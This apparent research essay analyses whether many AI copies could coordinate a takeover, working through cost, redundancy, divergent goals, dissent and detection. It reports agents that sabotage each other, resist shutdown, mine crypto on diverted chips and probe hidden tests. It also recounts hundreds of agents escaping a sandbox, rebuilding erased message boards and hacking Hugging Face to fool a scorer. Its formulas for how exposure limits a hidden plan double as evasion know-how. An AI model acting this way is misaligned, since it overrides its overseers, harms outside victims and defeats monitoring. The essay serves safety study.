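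Wu and colleagues measured teams of 1 to 32 agents building web applications. Total token use rose with team size, while tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents for most applications. They treat eight agents as the efficient size, but this part of their study didn't measure the quality of the software. An agent that does little also lowers the average, so eight may not be the best number for getting the work done.

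Poor organisation explains some of the failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 types under three headings: system design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of results. Breakdowns between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another had said, made up about 37% of the failures in an early version of the study. The models tested were from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the proportions may have changed. Better design can remove some of these failures. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), a study of agents pursuing business goals, reports that groups outperformed single agents.

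### Which backups stay cheap

Backup attempts need the least coordination when one copy can complete and check each attempt alone, as with writing a program or searching for a useful piece of information. Adding another such attempt requires only an entry on the list of routes and perhaps one message at the end, so limits on communication would do little to prevent these attempts.

Backups that each need a team take more effort, mostly because the instances within each team have to coordinate. The sample budget earlier had 20 routes with 50 instances each. Each team has 1,225 possible pairs, so 20 separate teams have 24,500, while a single project with all 1,000 instances would have 499,500. Each additional team therefore adds the same amount of coordination, whereas each instance added to a single project has more instances to coordinate with than the one before. But if the copies are bad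 at working in teams of 50, all 20 teams may fail for that reason, and having 20 of them won't help much.

Separate teams also lose the benefit of sharing their successes, but the copies could recover much of it by communicating only when one of them completes a step. If the result is money or a working program, the next copies can use it directly, but if they have to understand half-finished work, they may lose some information in the handover. In an experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, agents taking turns on the same code succeeded in about half the cases, which was better than pairs working at the same time on clashing changes but worse than one agent doing everything.

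Suppose one in ten handovers in the five-step plan fails. If the fault is in the record that the successful copy leaves, it stops all five attempts at the next step, and the plan's chance of success falls from 85% to about 56%. If each receiving copy instead has its own one-in-ten chance of misunderstanding a good record, the plan's chance of success falls only to about 79%. It would therefore be worth having several copies check a record before the others rely on it.

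Newer models are closing some of the gap, but unevenly. The later models largely avoided the merging problems of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Mythos 5 did far better than the others at combining private facts. Yet Opus 4.8, which merged its work well in the game experiment, still did badly when two agents had to make closely connected changes. Mediratta and colleagues published their results in November 2026 but didn't include the newer Opus 5.5. Anthropic concludes that greater intelligence doesn't automatically improve coordination.

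More capable models may also need teams less. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, although the statistical support for an exact threshold is weak. As single copies become able to complete longer routes alone, an AI could add backups without having to make copies work well together. It would still need teams for routes too large for one copy, or for work that must happen in several places at once.

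## Copies that diverge in goals or behaviour

Copies that coordinate well will still not carry out a joint plan if their goals differ. Bostrom's copy clan avoids this problem only because he defines its members as sharing a goal, and the definition doesn't settle whether identical programs would share one.

Copies of one model can end up with different goals in at least three ways. People or other instances may instruct them to pursue different goals. A goal may refer to the copy that holds it, as "finish my task" and "keep me running" do, so the same words describe a different outcome for each copy. Copies may also diverge during a long run as they build up different memories or undergo further training.

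### Two copies that each want to survive

Suppose that two instances have identical weights and contexts. Each wants to keep running, and the hardware has room for only one. Both would state their goal as "I want to continue", but "I" refers to a different instance in each case, so their interests conflict even though they agree about every fact.

A goal about the state of the world does not divide the copies in this way. If both want a certain law repealed, either can shut down without losing anything by its own standards, as long as the other continues the work equally well.

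Copies with opposed interests can still avoid a fight. If fighting carries a 20% chance of destroying both copies, each has a 40% chance of surviving, whereas a coin toss gives each 50%. Both should prefer the toss before it happens, but the loser then has nothing to gain by keeping its word. *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they are created, with property rights and contracts to hold them to the agreement. Copies plotting a takeover couldn't take a broken contract to court, so they would have to police one another, which copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

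The post is a reply to Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which discusses software emulations of human brains. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population in doing so. That would be a disaster for self-concerned individuals, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies and would regard the losses as no worse than an ordinary day's deletions.

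Redundancy requires copies that are willing to risk being deleted. If twenty copies take twenty risky routes, most will fail, and the owner may delete the ones it catches. Copies that care only about the outcome can accept this, but copies that care about their own survival would each want the safest route or prefer to let the others take the risk.

It is uncertain how much each AI copy would care about its own survival. Sotala repeats a common argument that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, because an agent has to exist to work towards it. The argument is weaker for a copy with a goal about the world, since another copy can do the work instead. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models tested acted to protect both themselves and other models without being given that goal. This doesn't show what copies would do if only one of them could continue.

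A copy might also have a broad idea of what counts as itself. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He notes that the survey asked whether a person continues to exist later, not about two copies that exist at the same time.

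Even a self-concerned AI would have a reason to make its copies less self-concerned. Shulman points out that if an AI, A, creates copies B and C and cares about them equally, A will usually get more of what it wants if B and C care equally about each other. To act on this, A would have to be able to change its copies' goals, and do so before they had interests of their own to defend.

### Three instances with incompatible tasks

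Anthropic tested what copies do when their instructions conflict. In each run, three instances of one model worked on the same Python software from separate virtual machines. Each instance was told to convert it to a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic carried out 120 four-hour runs with each model.

Instances of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

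- Force: one instance locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one refused to go on.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- No settlement: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With the model Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, but the Mythos models often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards. Anthropic concludes that the ability to resolve such conflicts doesn't simply grow with a model's other abilities.

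Identical weights therefore did not prevent conflict, although they may have made it easier to end. In many of the successful runs, the instances worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in. That is a good result for an employer, but copies trying to seize power would expose themselves by calling in a human.

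Some Mythos 5 instances that had been assigned different programming languages agreed to choose one by testing which gave the fastest program. The instance assigned Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The instances whose languages lost accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set. Copies can drop an assigned goal in favour of an agreement with other copies, and instances working for different customers would have to do this to join a common plan.

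In the experiment, Anthropic deliberately gave the instances incompatible goals and initially hid them from one another. Copies that started with a shared goal and knew about each other would avoid this conflict. The experiment is a better guide to what happens when an AI tries to recruit copies that already have jobs, because those copies may see the recruiter as an obstacle to their work.

### Goals that change during a long run

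Copies that start with the same goal may not keep it. Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from its instructions goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having agents manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then used news stories and emails to push it towards the other aim without ordering it to change.

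All four tested models drifted from their goals to some extent. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. More emphatic instructions reduced drift in every model.

Arike and colleagues also studied intrinsification, in which an agent adopts a means to its goal as a permanent aim. They had agents pursue a temporary goal before returning to the main one, and the agents drifted more from the main goal when the temporary phase had lasted longer. A copy that spends months raising money for a plan might similarly keep accumulating money when the plan requires the copy to spend it.

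Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the old GPT-4o-mini. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 followed its instructions consistently across the versions of the test. Most models also varied considerably between runs, so copies given the same record might not all react the same way.

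In another of their tests, each model continued from a record of its own actions. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to call for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers mostly switched. Agents hardly ever mixed the two goals. A fresh copy of standard Sonnet with the new instructions would presumably have minimised emissions. Two copies with the same weights and the same current instructions could therefore work directly against each other because of what one of them had done earlier.

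The goals in these experiments came from instructions. In many takeover scenarios, the AI's goal comes from training, so every copy has it in its weights from the start. A trained goal might survive a long run better than an instructed one, but experiments with instructed goals can't show whether it does.

Memory stored outside the model also changes what an agent does. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about cost, and then gave them tasks where those traits were irrelevant. In all eight models, the memories affected the settings the agents chose when using other software. The rate of degraded choices was 0.38 to 0.83 with these memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The researchers had refined the 105 test scenarios to bring out the effect, so it is probably weaker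 in ordinary use.

In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents rewrite their own principles. They placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water was scarce. The agents' starting profiles ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless, and each agent could revise its stated values and limits when it reflected on its memories. In one set of three runs, between four and nine of the 25 agents changed their stated limits. A character called Hale began all nine runs with the same profile. Hale revised it five times in one run and died before reflecting in six others.

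The study is small, and a change in what an agent writes about itself does not necessarily change how it acts. Drift might also bring copies closer together. Ng and colleagues say that when a ruthless character adds a rule that protects others, one explanation is that the model is returning to the helpful and harmless character its developer trained into it. Copies assigned to a hostile plan might also drift back toward that character.

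Restoring a copy's original instructions may not undo changes in its behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher changed a GPT-4.1 mini agent's self-description from careful to decisive, then restored the old description after the agent had built up memories under the new one. The agent's behaviour did not return to its starting point.

Shulman's remedy for drift is to delete each copy after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state. This is easy with a language model, since every new instance starts from the same weights, but deleting a copy also deletes its experience. *Shulman On Superorgs* objects that copies adapted to different tasks may be hard to merge, and that the copy with the best average performance may be much worse at each task than a specialist. A language model can leave notes for its replacement,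 but several of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini picked up its drift from such a record.

### Whether copies would take each other's side

AI systems with a common origin may have similar values by default, according to one argument in the literature on scheming (an AI hiding its goals until it can act on them). Successive models from one developer share much of their design and training data. If one model cares about an outcome and expects a later model to care about it too, it has a reason to help the later model gain power, even without a deal. The argument should be stronger for copies, which have the same weights.

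Whether copies of an AI model pursue the same outcome depends on what their values refer to. If training gives a model the goal of bringing about some state of the world, its copies share that goal. If the model instead values its own survival or reward, its copies have similar values but opposed interests, like two instances competing for one place. Further training could also make copies diverge. If a developer trained one copy for legal work and another for programming, they might still share most of their goals, but each would have less reason to be sure of it.

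Shared starting goals can also work against a takeover. If training produces a model without the goal of gaining power, all its copies start without that goal, and an instance that acquires it during a long run would be among many copies that lack it.

Menon and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Panickssery et al. and Xu et al., suggesting that more advanced models may recognise their own outputs and prefer them to those of other models. But preferring a familiar style of writing is very different from taking risks for another copy. In the Anthropic games described earlier, whether agents cooperated or betrayed one another depended on the game.

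Copies with different goals could still bargain. An AI might recruit others, even ones unlike itself, by offering them a share of whatever it gains. But they would have to believe that it would keep its promise after it had won, when they could no longer do much to enforce it.

### Variety against unity

Differences between copies, such as in their instructions, information, memories or training, make their attempts less likely to fail for the same reason, but they can also lead the copies to want different things. An AI that varies its copies to protect against shared mistakes may therefore weaken their common purpose.

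How much this matters depends on what a dissenting copy does. In the earlier example, twenty attempts had about a 20% chance of success on a single route and a 64% chance when each copy took a different route. Suppose that the variety needed to spread the copies out also gives each one some chance of turning against the plan, independently of the others:

| Chance that each copy dissents | Plan succeeds if dissenters only stop work | Plan succeeds if one dissenter can end it |
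|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64% | 52% |
| 5% | 62% | 23% |
| 10% | 60% | 8% |

Variety among the copies is well worth having if dissenters merely stop work. But if any dissenter can end the plan, variety helps only when each copy's chance of dissent is below about 6%. Above that, twenty uniform copies on one route would do better, provided they stay loyal. The AI could also use fewer copies. At a 10% chance of dissent per copy, eight copies on eight routes have about a 14% chance of success, nearly twice that of twenty.

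Copies may not dissent independently, though, because a fact or argument that would turn one copy against the plan might turn every copy that came across it. If there were a 5% chance that all twenty dissented together, and they otherwise all stayed loyal, the plan would have a 61% chance of success, instead of 23% with independent dissent. Correlated loyalty therefore makes extra attempts less risky for the plan, although correlated failures make them less useful.

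This suggests that an AI should vary the routes and keep the goal fixed, for instance by giving every copy the same statement of purpose but a different assignment. The evidence on drift shows that this is harder than it sounds, because memories and past work affected what agents pursued even when the stated goal stayed the same. *Shulman On Superorgs* makes the same point about large minds, whose values may be hard to separate from the rest of the mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may also change, and finding and removing the differences may take substantial resources.

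### A dissenting copy and a human defector

Human conspirators usually defect because of fear of prison, money, a quarrel or a guilty conscience. Threats and bribes would have little effect on a copy that doesn't care about its own survival or wealth. It might dissent for other reasons, such as honesty instilled in training or loyalty to the user whose task it is doing. Nobody has measured how often copies dissent, and Grimes's estimates for people, about 4 to 245 leaks a year per million, can't be used as a substitute.

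Dissent also becomes more likely as the number of copies grows. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of dissenting, the chance that at least one dissents is negligible among twenty copies but 63% among a million. Secrecy is therefore much harder to maintain in the vast populations that Karnofsky and Amodei describe than in a plan with a few dozen attempts.

A human defector can usually give away only the people and plans they know about. How much a copy can reveal depends first on its context. If the copies share everything they learn, as Bostrom's copies do, any one of them can reveal the entire plan. If each copy knows only its own route, it can reveal little more than a member of an isolated cell could, but the copies lose the benefits of sharing.

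But a defecting copy, unlike a human defector, is evidence about the others, because they have the same weights. Shulman describes how an organisation could check the loyalty of an emulation by testing copies of a saved version in staged situations and watching its software directly. Investigators could use the same method on a dissenting instance. They could restart it from one saved state as often as they liked, question each copy differently, and learn something about how undiscovered instances were likely to reason. They would still have to check whether the instance's original report was true, since a model can be mistaken about a plot.

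Most of a parallel takeover plan does not require every copy to agree. A plan with twenty-five attempts can do almost as well if several copies pursue other goals, and copies that refuse to take part do not harm the plan if they keep quiet. A single dissenter can stop the plan while it still depends on secrecy, if the dissenter can give convincing evidence to someone with the power and time to act on it. One dissenter is also enough to stop the plan if that copy holds something all the others need, such as the only record of a completed step, or if a step requires every copy to take part. Once the copies no longer need secrecy and have backups for every copy and resource, a single dissenter can do little.

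The ratio of power-seeking instances to the rest also matters. If a thousand instances out of a million seek power, they are more than enough to try every route in the sample budget. But the other 999,000 have the same abilities, and people could use them to look for the thousand.

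## How visible many running copies are

People looking for a thousand power-seeking instances among a million would need some sign of what those instances were doing. Running copies use chips that somebody pays for, send messages and requests that computers record, and sometimes affect people outside the plan. The visibility premise, that extra copies add little exposure, holds only if these traces grow slowly as the AI adds copies.

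### Chips and the bill

When each copy works alone, chip use grows in proportion to the number of copies. At the sample budget's price of $10 an instance-hour, 20 instances cost $200 an hour and 1,000 cost $10,000. When copies work together on one large project, the cost can rise faster because they also use tokens on one another's messages. Kim and colleagues give this explanation for the steep rise in rounds of reasoning in their larger teams.

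In one real case, security alerts led people to an AI that was using chips without permission. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, an agent model. During the training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. When the violations kept recurring, they compared the alert times with their training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. Among other things, the agent had diverted chips from training to cryptocurrency mining. The task instructions did not call for this, and it raised the team's costs.

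The team reported this itself and gave no figures for the chips or money involved. Nothing in the account suggests that several copies were working together or seeking power, but it shows that one use of chips can leave more than one trace. The mining raised the bill, but the team first learned of the problem from network traffic. The alerts didn't identify the agent as the cause, so the team had to match two sets of records to work out what had happened. It then created training data to teach the model to avoid such behaviour. So discovering what one instance has done can lead a developer to change the weights that every later copy will have.

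According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), agents inside four leading AI companies could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust at that time.

### Messages and requests

If twenty teams work separately, they produce about twenty times the traffic of one team. Traffic within a team can grow faster than the team's size, at least at first. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded every message in 1,902 runs by teams of coding agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a task where each agent held part of a specification, the average number of messages rose from 6 with two agents to 71 with eight. On another, where each agent built part of a chain of processing steps, doubling the team almost quadrupled the number of messages. Much of the growth came from a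 round of introductions early in each run.

The number of messages sent stopped growing in the largest teams. On a chain of sixteen steps, teams of eight and teams of sixteen both sent about 47 messages, because the larger teams relied more on messages addressed to everyone. Those messages have more recipients in a larger team, so if every other agent read them, the number of messages received would still have risen from about 120 to about 520. Whether the trace levels off therefore depends on whether it is measured in messages sent or received.

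Copies also send requests to systems outside the team, and these requests can multiply without getting more work done. In one run of Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents flooded a system of limited capacity with about 20,000 requests for every job it accepted. Once such a system is full, another agent adds requests but no finished work. Anthropic doesn't compare different numbers of agents, so we can't tell from the experiment how steeply requests grow as agents are added. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents agree on rules might prevent the flood, depending on the model and its instructions. Copies with a common goal would have good reason to use one.

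Many requests can also form a pattern that no single request shows. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three rival AI developers of using its Claude models without permission to train their own. People ran these campaigns, which involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. One of the prompts might look harmless alone, but Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic detected the largest campaign, with over 13 million exchanges, while it was still running, but three cases are too few to tell whether its size was the reason.

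Unlike these accounts, copies running a takeover plan might not all ask for the same thing. Twenty copies on twenty different routes would make more varied requests than twenty copies retrying one route. Varying the routes makes the attempts less likely to fail together, and it could also make the pattern less obvious. But copies of one model tend to act alike even when nobody tells them to.

### Actions that people notice

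The number of actions that outsiders notice depends on what the copies do. A copy that tests a program in private adds none, but one that applies for a loan or approaches an official deals with at least one person who may remember it. If every attempt involves one such person, the number of potential witnesses grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

The chance of exposure can grow faster if people compare notes and recognise that the attempts are alike. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Someone who received two letters with such similar wording might suspect a common author. Suppose that each pair of attempts independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the plan away like this. Twenty attempts form 190 pairs and have a 17% chance of exposure, while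 a hundred attempts form 4,950 pairs and have a 99% chance.

Agents may also do conspicuous things outside their task. Destefanis and Aste found that their agents looked for the hidden tests used to grade them, although no instruction mentioned this. The researchers then replaced the tests with marked placeholder files and ran 244 more trials. Agents tried to access the files in about four fifths of these trials. An AI organising a plan would have to allow for such unrequested behaviour from its own copies, as well as for the visible actions the plan requires.

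### The limit that exposure sets

An AI can keep trying only until someone exposes the plan and stops it. Suppose it makes one attempt per round, and each round succeeds with probability p and exposes the plan with probability d. Assume that rounds are independent, as are success and exposure within a round. Exposure prevents further attempts, but a success in the same round still counts.

The AI gets another round only if the current one neither succeeds nor exposes the plan, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). It is then back where it started. If S is its chance of ever succeeding, then

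S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × S,

and solving for S gives

S = p ÷ (p + d − pd).

This is a ceiling on the AI's chance of success, however many rounds it attempts. With p = 5% and d = 2%, the ceiling is 72%. If d rises to 5%, it falls to 51%.

| Rounds the AI can afford | Chance of success with no exposure | With d = 2% | With d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 55% | 45% |
| 50 | 92% | 70% | 51% |
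| 100 | 99% | 72% | 51% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 72% | 51% |

The price of a copy does not appear in the formula. Cheaper copies let the AI pay for more rounds, but it is unlikely to reach most of them. When d is 2%, the undertaking ends in success or exposure after 14 or 15 rounds on average, and has a 3% chance of lasting beyond fifty. The ceiling depends mainly on how large d is compared with p. The AI would have to reduce d to about 0.6% to raise the ceiling to 90% while p stays at 5%.

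Extra copies can even lower the ceiling. Suppose each copy running in a round has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the plan. Then d is about 2% with twenty copies and about 5% with fifty. If the thirty extra copies don't improve the round's chance of success, the ceiling falls from 72% to about 52%. To make up for the added exposure, the extra copies would have to raise p from 5% to more than 11%.

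A plan with several steps risks exposure at each one. If p were 5% and d were 2% at each of five steps, the whole plan would have at most an 18% chance of success. This figure assumes that exposure during a successful round would still end the plan at every step except the last.

Some of the assumptions may understate the AI's chances. People who discover a plan might not understand it, or might fail to act in time. If only half of all discoveries led to an effective response, the relevant d would fall from 2% to 1%, and the ceiling would rise to 84%. Other assumptions favour the AI. After one unexplained incident, people may watch more closely, which would raise d in later rounds. Rounds are also independent only if each one uses a fresh route. If every attempt uses the single route described earlier, which has an 80% chance of being closed and a 25% chance of success per attempt if open,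 a d of 2% gives a ceiling of only 19%, although the average p is still 5%.

### Attempts made at the same time

The calculation changes when the AI makes several attempts in one round, because one attempt may expose the plan too late to stop the others. In the table below, each attempt has a 5% chance of success and its own 2% chance of exposing the plan, and the AI can run any number of rounds.

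| Attempts in each round | Ceiling if a success counts even when exposed | Ceiling if the plan must also stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 71% |
| 5 | 75% | 68% |
| 20 | 84% | 56% |
| 100 | 99% | 13% |

The middle column applies to a step that ends before anyone can respond and that nobody can reverse. An open bid for control might be such a step, which would fit Karnofsky's scenario of one well-prepared attempt with enormous resources. Copies that need few resources do help here, because the AI has to supply the resources for all the attempts at once.

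The right-hand column applies to most earlier steps, where later work depends on secrecy. An AI that makes one attempt at a time can stop after the first success, while a hundred simultaneous attempts all carry their risk of exposure even if one would have been enough. The column may overstate the total risk if exposure depends on how many days the plan lasts rather than on the number of attempts, since simultaneous attempts take less time. But a hundred simultaneous attempts also use a hundred times as many chips at once, so a 2% risk for each may be too low.

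### Where heavy use is normal

An extra thousand instances would be obvious at a company that normally runs a hundred, but they might not stand out at one that runs a million. If they cost $10,000 an hour in total, that would be about 0.2% of what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Normal use may also grow a great deal. Roughly one thousand agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, expects the big AI companies to run swarms hundreds of times larger if they automate their research. A thousand instances would then be less than 1% of such a swarm. METR's president, Chris Painter, warned the same Senate hearing that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that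 companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

One reply is that the owner of the chips can keep better accounts of how they are used. A bank that handles billions can notice a missing $10,000 because it checks whether its accounts balance. A company could similarly require that every hour of chip time belong to an approved job. Counting hours and checking approvals is much less work than reading everything a million agents write, so Painter's warning about detailed supervision applies less here. For instances that already have an approved job, the company could compare the chip time they used with the work they finished.

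There is some evidence that companies can get better at detecting coordinated use. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic built tools to spot coordinated activity across many accounts, and it shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. It gives no figures for how well the tools work. The tools monitor outside customers, whereas a company checking its own agents already has records of its chips and jobs.

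Better accounts also cost money and may slow down legitimate work, so a company in a hurry might not keep them. If they made exposure more likely, they would lower the ceiling considerably. Raising d from 2% to 10% would lower it from 72% to 34%, whereas a tenfold fall in the price of compute would leave it at 72%.

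## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when agents it meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented case of many AI instances pursuing a shared aim without permission. The agents were trying to pass the test, not to take power, so the case doesn't show whether an AI would attempt a takeover, but it is the closest so far to a real trial of the four premises.

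Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26.

### From a message board to an attack

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. ExploitGym's creators say 30–40% of tasks are like this, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents given one of these tasks often looked for a way to cheat.

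Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of July 8 (all times are UTC), an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas in a shared system that other agents could read. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

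The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer, the software that graded them, would also check how they had obtained it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn more about the scorer. Early on July 11, one agent found a way in, and hundreds joined the attack that day. They gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

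At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. All eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### Running on OpenAI's budget

OpenAI supplied the agents' running time, and some had enough to continue for days. It withheld the size of their budgets, so outsiders can't work out exactly what the attack cost. About 21 hours passed between the first break-in and the moment when so many agents stopped. If all 700 had worked on the attack throughout, at the sample budget's price of $10 an instance-hour, the compute would have cost

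700 × 21 × $10 = $147,000,

or about $320,000 at the $22 an hour reported for Anthropic's automated researchers. Many agents joined later, which would lower the total, but agents that reason at great length may cost more per hour. Even several times this amount would be small for a leading AI company, so the attack supports the cost premise for whoever owns the chips.

The agents had limited running time. The agent that started the message board was running out of time when another agent arrived with the same task and much more time. The first agent gave the newcomer its notes so that the research could continue. Agents organising risky experiments looked for volunteers that had little time left anyway.

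The board gained many members when OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, and activity fell sharply when many runs ended on July 12. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the runs ended, but they suspect an outside process killed them, because two batches of agents with different starting times stopped together. If so, hundreds of agents depended on a process they neither controlled nor expected. Pursuing several lines of work didn't protect them, because all the agents ran on the same company's hardware.

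### Several lines of work and one shared mistake

Before the attack, the agents pursued three broad approaches to fooling the scorer, along with supporting projects such as getting better internet access. An AI that wanted to avoid depending on one route would spread its attempts in roughly the same way.

The agents didn't stay spread across different routes. When one agent confirmed on July 11 that the first break-in had worked, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Within hours, over 90% were. The board let hundreds of agents build on one agent's success, as the five-step plan requires, but news of that success also led them to leave the other routes.

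Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful, which makes moving everyone harder to justify. One leading agent hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs used in the test. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it then seems to have lost interest in the attack.

The mistaken belief about the scorer wasted more effort. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to get around, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag. The agents had inferred the check from the published paper on ExploitGym, and agents already on the board passed the belief on to newcomers. Hundreds of agents then worked for days to get around a check that did not exist. This is a common-cause failure like those in the laboratory studies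 of conformity, but on a much larger scale. Adding agents did not make it less likely, because they had read the same paper and talked to one another.

The agents corrected some of their other mistakes. Their working environments sometimes restarted without warning, and agents at first attributed this to memory errors, but they dropped that theory when others reported restarts it couldn't explain. Another agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no wave came then. Events could contradict these theories, but nothing comparable tested the agents' belief about the scorer. An agent stopped running once it submitted an answer and normally couldn't tell the others how it had done, so the agents didn't know that they'd had a working answer almost from the start.

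Agents could also fail together by copying one another's experiments. On July 9, several tried the same risky experiment on their own runs, and seven agents stopped within five minutes. In the surrounding 16 hours, no more than four agents stopped in any other five-minute period. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to confirm that the experiment was the cause.

Redundancy worked better for the agents' communications. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6, and two days later agents in the new runs built replacements by a different method. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, counts four boards in this incident and at least two other places on the internet where the agents communicated. Closing the main board would probably not have isolated them for long. By July 13, when Hugging Face shut them out and the period studied ended, agents had also resumed their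 attacks on OpenAI's own systems, but they had found no general way to fool the scorer.

### Volunteers, quarrels and refusals

The agents were united partly because a general way to cheat would help them all and one agent's success did not hurt the others, even though each had its own task. Their tasks did not put them in conflict, unlike those of the three instances that Anthropic told to convert the same software.

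OpenAI had also trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, so identical weights alone may not explain why its instances cooperated. Agents running on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, joined in, so cooperation did not require identical weights.

Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, the 1,200 that did were at most 6% of the total. Some may have found the board and stayed away, but many probably never came across it. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board if they were allowed to reason for longer, and 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. Of 533 agents active on the board before and during the attack, over 90% took part in the attack.

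No single agent was in charge. One agent acted as the main coordinator before the attack and issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, though its share fell from about 20% to about 5% as other coordinators took over. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to it. Its reasoning included a complaint about "too many duplicate efforts". Several overlapping coordinators were enough to direct hundreds of agents in this attack, although they wasted some of the effort. This is evidence against one objection to Karnofsky's scenario, which was that it seems to need a central body issuing joint plans.

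The agents developed rules for managing shared resources, such as naming an owner for each one and letting others veto changes. In one case, the owner of a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate announced that it would upload a backup, waited for objections and then uploaded it. The owner thanked it on returning. Other cases went badly. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and took their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had changed shared code that it had asked others to leave alone. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents began signing their messages so that others could verify who had sent them.

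Many agents ran experiments that could end their own runs or make them fail their tasks, because the results might help the others. Redundancy requires this willingness to take losses. But some of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen the flag in a way they thought was forbidden and believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. Other agents used this to pressure them. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment for two hours, a second agent replied that the volunteer's score was already lost, while the results would "save hundreds". The volunteer appears to have gone ahead.

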